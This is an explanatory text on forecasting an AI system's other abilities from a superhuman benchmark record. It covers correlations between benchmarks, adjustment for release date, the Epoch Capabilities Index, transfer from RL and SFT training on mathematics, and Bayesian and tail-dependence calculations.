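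Model size can inflate correlations, as release date can. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of puzzle, from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between scores on any two kinds was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters, the adjustable values in its network, and correlated the prediction errors. The average fell to 0.48, so size explains part of the correlation, but much of it remains.

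Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. In the basic analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests share. An analysis that adjusted for size instead found two large factors, accounting for 41% and 36%. But that analysis also rescaled the scores, and the rescaled scores gave 41% and 37% even without the adjustment for size. The rescaling, more than the adjustment, seems to have split the dominant factor.

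Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish their models' size, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The data came from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept only the first factor, whose eigenvalue of 9.53 was above the threshold of 1.79. The second factor's eigenvalue was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Release date accounted for half the variation in the first factor.

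To see how dominant that factor was, Zhu extracted three factors and calculated the first one's share of the variation they captured together. The share was 74.5% before adjusting for date and 59.6% after. The drop of 14.9 points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to +32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop or with one twice as large. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance and reported that the drop missed it. With only one entry per base model, the drop was 24.1 points.

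### Release date also carries real progress

Adjusting for date removes real gains in ability along with any artefact, because later models have better data, algorithms and training. Zhu accepts this and describes the result as what benchmarks measure beyond what can be known from the date. If one improvement in training made models better at both mathematics and contract work, the adjustment would hide part of the link the evaluator is looking for.

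An evaluator can take both sides into account because the new system's release date is known. The starting estimate for the target ability should be the average of current models, which already includes general progress. The correlation should then cover only what the superhuman result adds to what the release date predicts. Using a correlation pooled over several years would count the same progress twice.

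The figure that fits this purpose is the partial correlation, which holds the date d constant:

r(xy·d) = (r(xy) − r(xd) × r(yd)) / √[(1 − r(xd)²)(1 − r(yd)²)]

The average correlation between Zhu's benchmarks was 0.79. If two of them correlated 0.79 with each other and each correlated 0.7 with release date, their partial correlation controlling for release date would be (0.79 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.59. The record would still be useful evidence, but weaker than the published correlation suggests.

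### Economic tests

Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work. In one, models produce professional documents. In another, they complete tasks on a command line, and in the other two they serve simulated customers. Zhu wanted to know whether these tests measure something that academic tests miss, and two methods led to opposite conclusions.

Zhu's factor analysis does not support treating the economic benchmarks as a separate group. Parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many factors to keep, supported only one, even after the adjustment for date. The economic benchmarks formed a group only when Zhu extracted three factors.

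Zhu's other method was to hide one economic benchmark at a time and predict its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors' gain over the average was small but clearly above zero with the simple linear methods that predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well, the average did better.

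Both answers can be right. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it stands out from the noise in a table of 96 rows, but patterns too small to pass that test can still improve a forecast. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to economic work. An evaluator should therefore start from a model's general level, then adjust the estimate modestly based on the model's profile of strengths.

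Even Zhu's three-factor forecasts had a typical error of 0.43 standard deviations. An evaluator probably couldn't do better, because the eleven predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks. An ability unlike anything on the leaderboard would be harder to predict.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the idea of one dominant dimension into a score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

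score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If it is one unit more capable and the slope is 2, it should score 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. Because benchmarks share some models, two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

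Ho and colleagues fitted their statistical model to 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 AI models with 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that a single number cannot fully capture what an AI model can do, but the fit was good, explaining on average 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

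Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and 170 in mathematics, which means it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with an overall score of 170 would be expected to. The evaluator should not assume that its other abilities also exceed its overall score by four points.

The general index includes the mathematics benchmarks, so a mathematics record raises it directly. An evaluator who treats the record and the index as separate evidence counts the record twice. Recalculating the index without the record is safer.

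The index is also a poor guide to specialised systems. Epoch AI warns that they may score low despite being very capable in their own field. A system needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, so AlphaGo would not have one.

### Near-copies and missing scores

A table with thousands of models may contain far fewer independent cases. *AI Cartography* examines more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard of open models, but many are slightly retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes correlations look more precise than they are and gives large model families too much influence.

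A standard formula for clustered data shows how much this can reduce precision. If 4,000 models come in families of 40, and the correlation between members of a family is 0.5, the table is only as precise as one with 4,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.5), or about 200, independent models.

In *AI Cartography*, the source of an entry accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, twice as much as the model's architecture. After the study controlled for size, source and type of training, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A record-holder is therefore in the least stable part of the ranking.

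Missing scores create a different problem, because they are not missing at random. Testers run new, difficult benchmarks on strong new models and stop running old ones. Krakauer's full table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks was only 42% complete, with the gaps concentrated where the model and the benchmark came from different periods. Zhu used only complete rows, which avoided having to fill in missing scores but cut 421 configurations to 96. Those 96 were the ones that had been run on the economic tests, so the results may not hold for the rest.

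### Choosing the reference class

The best reference class consists of systems that resemble the new one in design and training, came out at about the same time, and have scores on both abilities. Each base model should appear only once. Such a class is usually small, so it gives an imprecise estimate of the correlation. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.77. With 100 models, the range is about 0.34 to 0.63.

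One solution is to use models from several years and adjust for release date. This assumes that abilities were related in the same way throughout that period, but reasoning models may have changed the relationship. The evaluator should therefore calculate the correlation once with recent models alone and once with all models after the adjustment. If the two figures are close, either can be used. If they are far apart, the recent figure is more relevant but less certain, and the forecast for the target ability should have a wider margin of error.

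For GPT-6 Astra, a sensible class would be the general models that several companies released in 2026. A language model trained almost entirely on proofs would not belong in that class, even though it runs on the same kind of network. The proof-trained model may have no close peers with scores on both abilities, and the evaluator would then have to rely mainly on the details of its training.

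## Finding out how the skill was trained and whether training transfers

Abilities can correlate across models simply because richer developers spend more on all of them, so an evaluator can't tell from a correlation whether training one ability will improve another. If a company spends another $10 million on mathematics alone, its model will probably score higher on theorems but may not improve on contracts.

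Transfer is a change in one ability, for better or worse, that results from training on another. Researchers can find out whether mathematics training transfers by further training a copy of a model only on mathematics, then giving the original and the copy the same tests. Both have the same size and earlier training, so any difference in scores larger than test noise comes from the mathematics training.

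Outsiders can't retrain the leading commercial models, so researchers use small open ones to test whether training transfers. When a commercial model achieves the superhuman result, the evaluator has to ask the developer how it trained the skill, then look for experiments that used similar training.

### What to ask the developer

- What did the developer train the model on after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text? How much of that later training targeted the record-setting skill?
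- Did the model imitate example answers, or did it make its own attempts and receive rewards? What decided whether an attempt had succeeded?
- Did the developer also train the target ability, or anything close to it?
- Did benchmark questions influence the choice of training data?
- Did the record run use a tool, prompt or harness that the developer built for that task?
- How did the model score on other abilities just before and just after the specialised training?

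Before-and-after scores are the most valuable item on this list. A developer that kept the earlier version of its model can get them by testing both versions, which outsiders can't do.

Benchmarks can shape a model even if no test question leaks into its training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects the pretraining documents most similar to a set of more than 14,000 benchmark questions. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to any question, so a search for copied questions would probably find nothing. A developer using this method could truthfully deny training on the test, but the model would still have an advantage on it.

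Task-specific tools matter because the system can't use them on other tasks. Suppose a system sets a record in theorem proving with software that rejects every faulty proof until the system produces a valid one. It won't have that help when it reviews contracts, because no software can confirm that a contract review is complete.

### Training on mathematics alone

Developers usually add a specialised skill in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes its own attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely.

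Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) began *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by auditing more than 20 open reasoning models. They used four mathematics tests, four tests of other reasoning (science, coding, planning and healthcare exams) and four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. In the main comparison, all nine SFT models got worse on the tests that need little reasoning, while four of the five RL models improved. The difference between the two methods was less clear on the tests of other reasoning, where eight of the nine SFT models improved and six of them carried over more of their mathematical gain than the two weakest RL models.

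The audited models also differed in size, starting point and training data, so Huan and colleagues trained copies of a single model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded the RL copy only for correct final answers. For the SFT copies, a larger Qwen model wrote solutions, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. One SFT copy imitated solutions with long reasoning, and another imitated solutions written with the larger model's thinking mode off.

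On the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, the original model scored 13.0%, the RL copy 55.7% and the long-reasoning SFT copy 52.0%. The two copies improved by similar amounts there, but on the tests that need little reasoning, the original model averaged 45.7%, the RL copy 53.2% and the long-reasoning SFT copy 21.1%.

Huan and colleagues asked each copy for a resignation email and compared its wording with what the original model would most likely have written. The RL copy's email differed at 14 points, while the SFT copy's differed at 158, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a long calculation. RL trains the model on text it wrote itself, so it can raise the mathematics score with few changes. SFT pulls the model toward another model's style, even on tasks where that style does harm.

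The experiment doesn't completely isolate this difference, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, was 50 times as high in the SFT runs as in the RL run. Some of the damage may have come from the larger adjustments.

### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in one number. They first calculate the relative gain on each test:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

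The Transferability Index divides the average relative gain on a group of other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics, then multiplies by 100. An index of 50 means that scores on the other tests rose half as much as mathematics scores in relative terms, and a negative index means that they fell. The RL copy made the following gains.

| Test | Before | After RL | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
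| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 328% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 309% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 21% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 35% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 37% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 511% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 7% |

The average gain is 176% in mathematics and 148% in other reasoning, so the index is about 84. Most of the gain in other reasoning comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the original model did very badly. Without ACPBench, the index is 15, which indicates much weaker transfer.

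The index can also become very large when the model learned little mathematics. The SFT copy without long reasoning gained only 18% in mathematics on average, while its other-reasoning scores rose by 134% on average, again because of ACPBench. Dividing 134 by 18 and expressing the result as a percentage gives roughly the published index of +741.5. This copy got worse at coding and healthcare questions, and its index without ACPBench is −25.

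Small mathematical gains exaggerate losses in the same way. On the tests that need little reasoning, this copy has a higher average score than the long-reasoning copy, at 29.0% against 21.1%. But its index is −250.2, compared with −41.2, which would lead a reader to conclude that it suffered far more damage.

The published table also contains errors. It gives the RL copy an average of 60.0 for other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0. It lists indices of 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for long-reasoning SFT, but the scores beside them give 83.9 and 85.7, so SFT has the higher index. The RL copy still has the best average in all three groups of tests. An evaluator should use the individual scores and ignore the index, especially when a starting score or the gain in mathematics is small.

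### Learned skill or learned answer format

The original model's 10.7% on ACPBench is suspiciously low, because guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options would score 25%. The model probably failed to give its answers in a form that the marking software could read.

A later experiment supports this explanation. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same original model by RL on nearly the same mathematics problems. In their tests, the original model scored 54.3% on ACPBench and the RL copy scored 66.1%. The final score is close to the 65.4% that Huan and colleagues found, but the gain is 12 points instead of 55. The test set-up, including the answer format, seems to account for most of the 55-point gain. The remaining 12 points may come from better planning, though some of them could also come from format.

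A change in answer format can also make a model seem to have lost an ability. Cheng and colleagues found that SFT on mathematics cut Qwen's score from 35.8% to 0.0% on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether a statement contains false information. Even random answers should sometimes be right, so a score of zero almost certainly means that the model stopped answering in the required form.

Such failures still matter to a customer, who needs usable answers. But they are weak evidence that the model lacks the underlying ability, which a better prompt or a little more training might bring back. The evaluator should read a sample of the answers whenever a score is near zero or below chance.

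### The same data in two different models

Cheng and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems. The table gives some of their scores before and after RL.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
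| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Qwen improved at science and planning and got worse at using tools, while Gemma did the reverse. An evaluator who knew only that a developer had used RL on mathematics could not have predicted whether a model's scores on these tests would rise or fall.

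The comparison has two weaknesses. Gemma gained only about two points each on MATH500 and AIME 2024, so it had little new mathematical skill to transfer. Gemma had also already been trained to follow instructions, whereas Qwen was a base model that had only been pretrained, so Qwen had more to gain from just learning how to answer test questions.

SFT did more damage to both models. After training on the larger Qwen model's solutions, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen got worse on ten. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen was damaged less because its teacher came from the same family and already solved problems in similar ways.

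### Reweighting strategies the model already has

Cheng and colleagues explain these results by dividing a model's answer into two steps, choosing a strategy (such as algebra or a search through all the cases) and carrying it out. In their account, RL on mathematics makes rewarded strategies more common, and this change spreads to other tasks to the extent that the model represents them as similar to the training problems.

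In the idealised version of the theory, RL eventually removes every strategy except those with the most support from the training problems, and keeps the survivors in their original proportions. If the model carries out each strategy as well as before, success on a new task depends on this fraction:

chance of a suitable strategy after RL = P(favoured and suitable) / P(favoured)

Here P is the probability under the original model. Suppose that, on a new task, the original model recalls a fact 50% of the time, searches through cases 30% of the time and uses algebra 20% of the time. After training on mathematics, it uses only search and algebra, in the same ratio as before. If only search works on the new task, the chance of choosing a working strategy rises from 30% to 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. If only recall works, the chance falls from 50% to zero. Training can therefore improve or ruin performance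 on a new task without teaching the model any new strategy.

SFT is riskier in this theory because it reinforces only the strategies that appear in the example solutions. RL keeps all strategies that earn equal reward on the training problems, so it preserves more of the original model.

Cheng and colleagues checked the idea on 240 questions in mathematics, science and coding. They collected 16 answers per question from Qwen before and after RL, and used another language model to group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the original model used three methods, and the trained model used the most common of them, binary search, all 16 times.

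About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't prove that RL created new strategies, because a strategy the original model used 5% of the time would be absent from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

RL can make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, and sometimes extend the range of problems it solves in practice. On AIME 2024, RL raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. That drop amounts to two of the 30 problems, one of which the original model had solved only three times and the other only once. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the original model rarely solved, RL raised the single-attempt success rate from 4% to 10% and the share of problems solved at least once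 from 34% to 51%.

The theory explains why transfer is uneven, but evaluators can't yet use it to forecast which abilities will improve. They would need to know which strategies the training favoured and how closely the model associates the target task with the training problems, and benchmark scores don't show either.

### Which skills gain from training on others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six domains. They built GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems with answers that software can check, and used RL to train copies of two Qwen2.5 models, each on 3,000 problems from a single domain. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when trained on problems from other domains. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do without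 running it) and questions about tables only when trained on problems from the same domain.

Their explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data included so much mathematics, code and science that almost any RL can bring those skills out. They did not vary the pretraining data, so this is still a hypothesis. If it is right, training on other tasks is more likely to improve a target ability when the pretraining data included a lot of relevant material.

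The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. Switching from mixed to harder mathematics problems raised the smaller model's AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered its score on HumanEval, an easy coding test, from 82.3% to 73.1%. Its scores on harder coding tests barely changed. This result comes from a small model and a short training run, but record-setting systems may have the same problem, because their developers have a strong incentive to train on the hardest problems.

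An evaluator who starts from a victory at a game needs to know whether training on games improves other skills. Logic puzzles are close to games, because they have fixed rules and a clear test of success. In the GURU experiments, mathematics was one of the domains that gained from training on other domains, which included puzzles. However, mathematics scores are poor evidence of transfer in Qwen models. Cheng and colleagues point to earlier studies in which these models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. A convincing study of games would therefore also include a copy of the model trained with random rewards and a repeat of the experiment on a model from another family.

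Training on mathematics seems to transfer weakly to puzzles. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model whose RL training focused on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained on all six GURU domains scored 34.9%. On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and the other model scored 45.2%. The puzzle test gives credit for partly correct answers, so a score this close to zero may also reflect a formatting problem.

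In *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) found signs of transfer that a test right after the mathematics training would miss. They gave two small models a short round of SFT on mathematics, then RL on mathematics alone, and finally RL on six domains together. After the mathematics stage, science and table scores had risen, code and simulation scores had fallen, and logic scores were still near zero. The rise on tables conflicts with the GURU result, so even which domains improve depends on the model and the training.

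Yet the mathematics stage seemed to help once puzzle training began. The Qwen model finished at 93.8% on BoxNet with that stage and 88.8% without it. On Zebra puzzles, it scored 44.1% with the stage and 40.1% without it. The extra training may explain part of the difference, but Pang and colleagues may also have found a real benefit that the earlier tests could not detect. A model that fails at a target ability may need less training to acquire it than you would expect from its score.

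### From mathematics to law and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) included legal, medical and financial questions, which are closer to contract work than puzzles are. It first compared 18 open RL models with their starting models. On average, the RL models gained 2.87 points on the kinds of task they had trained on and lost 3.19 points on others.

The average improvement on trained tasks comes entirely from two coding models, which gained 30 and 25 points. The other 16 models lost an average of 0.2 points, and eight of the 18 did worse than before on the kind of task they were trained on. The models also differ in training data and method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL.

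Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems of a single kind. The copy trained on mathematics also improved at coding but got worse on the legal, medical and financial questions. The copy trained on code got worse on those questions too. The copy trained on knowledge-based questions from many subjects oddly got worse at such questions but improved at mathematics, which again suggests that mathematics scores are unusually easy to raise.

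Hu and colleagues argue that mathematics and code share strict, step-by-step reasoning, while law and finance require interpretation and judgement. When they repeated the mathematics experiment with a small Llama model, the gap between trained and untrained tasks was about five points, almost the same as for the first model. But the Llama model gained 1.4 points on untrained tasks, while the first model lost 1.8. These results suggest that training on mathematics helps law and finance much less than it helps mathematics. Whether it helps them slightly or harms them depends on the model.

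### When models have had unequal preparation

Decoupling is a high level of one ability without a matching level of another. Some apparent decoupling arises because a model was trained for one test and not the other. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt addressed this with train-before-test, which gives every model the same task-relevant training before comparing them. Wang and Heckel report that model rankings on related tests often disagreed under ordinary testing and agreed much more after this training.

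Wang and Heckel's own version, which narrowed the gap described earlier between mathematics models, has a similar effect on rankings. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematics, but ordinary testing ranked the models very differently on the two. Preparation brought the rankings much closer. The rankings on GSM8K and a close variant of it already agreed, and they still agreed after preparation.

The same problem can hide an ability in another field. Wang and Heckel tested models on diagnosing hospital cases from the patient's history, examination and test results. The models did poorly at first, but after preparation they were about as accurate as doctors. An evaluator who saw only the first scores might have concluded that the models were skilled in mathematics but not in diagnosis.

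But the choice of preparation can change the result. When Wang and Heckel prepared one model by SFT on 1,000 examples, its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on where the examples came from. With their own RL method, it varied by less than a point. Heavy preparation could also teach the ability the evaluator wants to measure. The score without preparation is the right one for a customer who will use the model as sold, and the score with preparation is the right one for someone who could train it further.

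### Rewards that software can check

Equal preparation can't remove every gap, because RL is much easier to apply to some tasks than to others. In the mathematics experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, training ran for 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts. Software can check that many final answers against a key at almost no cost, but paying lawyers to mark 1.6 million contract reviews would be prohibitively expensive.

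A verifiable reward is one that software can check automatically. Developers can apply RL most intensively where such rewards exist, which helps explain why models have advanced so quickly in mathematics and coding. This also biases the evidence that evaluators see, because superhuman scores are most likely on tasks with verifiable rewards, and many of the target abilities, such as legal judgement, have none.

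METR, the group behind the time-horizon measure, added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Two tasks are a small sample, but neither is close to anything software can mark.

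Professions such as law might change slowly even if models became much better at open-ended work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that how fast people and organisations change will limit society's transformation more than progress in AI capabilities will. The gap in ability could also narrow if developers find reliable ways to reward open-ended work. The GURU experiments took a step in that direction by using a small language model to judge free-form science answers that fixed rules could not mark. However, that judge had a reference answer to compare with, and a lawyer reviewing a new contract has none. An evaluator who wants to predict a model's performance on open-ended work from its mathematics record should therefore ask the developer what it used as a judge and how often human experts agreed with that judge.

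## Calculating how far to revise other estimates

An evaluator who has a checked score, a correlation and an account of the training can calculate how much to change an estimate. Suppose a system scores 4 standard deviations above the average of its reference class on task A, and the evaluator wants the chance that it would score more than 2 standard deviations above average on task B, which tests the target ability. If scores follow a bell curve, 2.3% of the reference class score that high on B, so the estimate before seeing the result on A is 2.3%.

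The inputs in this example are illustrative, although one of the correlations comes from real benchmarks.

### The basic rule

Standardised scores count standard deviations from the average, so each test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the standardised scores on A and B are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of the two follows a bell curve, and their correlation is r. The score on B then has two parts:

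B = r × A + √(1 − r²) × E

E stands for everything about B that A does not predict. It is independent of A, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The square root keeps the standard deviation of B at 1, because r² and 1 − r² add up to 1. When the score on A is x, the first part is fixed and only E is uncertain:

expected score on B = r × x

standard deviation of B = √(1 − r²)

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. With that correlation and x = 4, the expected score on B is 2.92 and the standard deviation is 0.68. The threshold of 2 is 1.35 standard deviations below the expected score, so the system has about a 91% chance of beating it. The table shows how much these results change with the correlation.

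| Correlation | Expected score on B | Standard deviation | Chance that B exceeds 2 | Chance that B exceeds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 0.73 | 2.92 | 0.68 | 91% | 6% |

Even at 0.73, the system is unlikely to be as far ahead on B as it is on A.

Epoch AI calculated its correlation of 0.73 from ranks because it expected the relationships between benchmark scores to be non-linear. If the scores are jointly normal, this corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.75, and the 91% becomes 93%. That difference is small compared with the others in this section.

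### Correcting for noise only once

The correlation in this rule is between observed scores, so noise has already pulled it toward zero and the rule needs no further correction for reliability. Suppose both tests have a reliability of 0.8. An evaluator who uses Kelley's formula to reduce the score from 4 to 3.2, and then multiplies by 0.73, corrects for noise twice. This evaluator expects 2.34 on B and puts the chance of exceeding 2 at only 69%.

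An evaluator who works with true abilities must correct both numbers. The true level on A is 3.2, and the correlation between the true abilities is 0.73 / 0.8, or about 0.91. Their product is again 2.92.

The correlation describes ordinary scores, so a score chosen as the best of many needs a separate correction. If the 4 was the highest of 20 runs, the earlier correction for picking the best run lowers the expected score on B to about 2.7.

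### Using a general factor

Suppose tasks A and B have loadings a and b on the general factor, g, and share nothing else. Their correlation is then a × b, and the rule works in two steps:

expected g = a × x

expected score on B = b × (a × x)

With loadings of 0.9 for A and 0.81 for B, a score of 4 on A implies an expected g of 3.6 and an expected score of 2.92 on B, the same answer as before. The factor model becomes useful when the evaluator also has the system's scores on other tests.

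Suppose a long list of other benchmarks, excluding the record, fixes the system's general level, g, at 2. The expected score on B is now 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, with a standard deviation of 0.59, and the chance of exceeding 2 falls from 91% to 26%. The record no longer affects the estimate, because in this model A and B are related only through g.

A system with a general level of 2 should score about 1.8 on A, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The actual score of 4 is five standard deviations higher, which would almost never happen if the one-factor model were right. The evaluator should check whether the developer trained the system for A in some special way.

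Real data support using several benchmarks instead of one. Ho and colleagues used their capability index to predict METR's time horizons for AI models. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median benchmark, among the 18 with enough data to compare, explained 62%. Both figures are higher because the data cover several years of models, but the index's advantage over single benchmarks is what a general factor would produce.

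Evaluators can improve the forecast further by accounting for a developer's known strengths. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Claude models do better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general index predicts. For a new Claude model, the evaluator could raise the coding forecast by the amount earlier Claude models usually exceeded theirs, unless Anthropic has changed its training.

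### Two explanations of the record

The evaluator can use the developer's account of the training to compare two explanations. Under "general improvement", the system got better at many things, and r is 0.73. Under "narrow training", it got better only at A, and r is 0. Suppose the evaluator considers the two explanations equally likely before seeing the score.

Bayes' rule updates those odds:

odds after the record = odds before × (chance of the record under general improvement / chance of the record under narrow training)

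The table gives illustrative chances of such a record. In the last row, the developer will not describe how it trained the system, and the evaluator thinks heavy task-specific training was as likely as no task-specific training.

| Task-specific training | Chance of the record under general improvement | Chance of the record under narrow training | Probability of general improvement | Chance that B exceeds 2 |
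|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% | 20% |
| None | 0.1 | 0.001 | 99% | 90% |
| Unknown | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% | 32% |

With heavy training, the odds of general improvement are 0.1 to 0.4, or one in five. The chance that B exceeds 2 is a weighted average of the chances under the two explanations:

0.2 × 91% + 0.8 × 2.3% = 20%

The score on A is the same in every row, but the estimate for B ranges from 20% to 90%. Asking the developer a question can therefore improve the estimate for B more than measuring A more precisely would.

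Statisticians call this pattern explaining away. Wet pavement suggests rain, but much less strongly once you learn that someone left a sprinkler on. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, describe it as reasoning in which confirming one cause "reduces the need to invoke alternative causes". Here, heavy training on A accounts for the record, so the evaluator has less reason to believe that the system has improved in general.

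Wellman and Henrion also show that confirming one cause can make another more likely when the causes work much better together than separately. Suppose heavy training produces the record 40% of the time in a generally strong system, but only 1% of the time in a weak one. Without heavy training, a strong system achieves the record 1% of the time and a weak one 0.1%. If strong and weak systems are equally common, a system that achieves the record without heavy training has a 91% chance of being strong, and one that achieves it with heavy training has a 98% chance.

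This second case is realistic for RL, which in the experiments described earlier mostly strengthened strategies the model already had. The evaluator should therefore ask whether the developer tried the same training on a weaker model. If it worked there too, the record is weak evidence about general ability.

The 20% also depends on two assumptions. If the evaluator had started at 80% for general improvement instead of 50%, the result after heavy training would be 47%. Narrow training may also transfer a little to other abilities. If r is 0.2 instead of 0 under that explanation, the 20% becomes 27%.

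After heavy training, the average forecast for B is 0.58, but that value isn't typical under either explanation. Narrow training puts B around 0, and general improvement puts it around 2.92. An evaluator should report both possibilities with their probabilities, because the modest average alone doesn't show the one-in-five chance of a very capable system.

### Extreme scores and tail dependence

Whether B would exceed 2 and whether it would be as extreme as A are separate questions. The second depends on how strongly the two abilities are related among the very best systems, which an ordinary correlation does not determine.

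The standard measure is the tail-dependence coefficient (Frahm, Junker and Schmidt, 2005, *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*). Of the systems that exceed a high threshold on A, a certain share also exceed an equally rare threshold on B. The coefficient is the value this share approaches as the thresholds rise without limit.

If the scores are jointly normal and r is below 1, the coefficient is zero, but it is not zero for a Student t copula. A copula describes how two scores are related after each is converted to a percentile, so it doesn't specify either score's own distribution. The t copula comes from dividing two correlated normal variables by the same random number. When that number is small, both variables end up far from average at once. This happens more often when a setting called the degrees of freedom is lower.

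For a t copula with ν degrees of freedom and correlation r, the coefficient is

λ = 2 × P(T > √[(ν + 1)(1 − r) / (1 + r)])

where T follows a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 4 and r = 0.73, the value under the square root is 0.78, its root is 0.88, and λ is about 0.42.

The next table compares the two cases at a correlation of 0.73. Scores on each test, taken alone, follow the same bell curve in both columns.

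| Threshold on both tests | Share of systems above it on A | Share of those also above it on B, joint normal | Share of those also above it on B, t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 55% | 58% |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 35% | 47% |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 20% | 43% |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 10% | 42% |
| Limit | – | 0% | 42% |

At one standard deviation the two cases are almost the same, but at four standard deviations they differ by a factor of four. A limit of zero does not make the abilities independent, as Malevergne and Sornette point out in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*. In the joint normal case, a system above four standard deviations on A still has a 10% chance of being above four on B, compared with 0.003% for a system picked at random.

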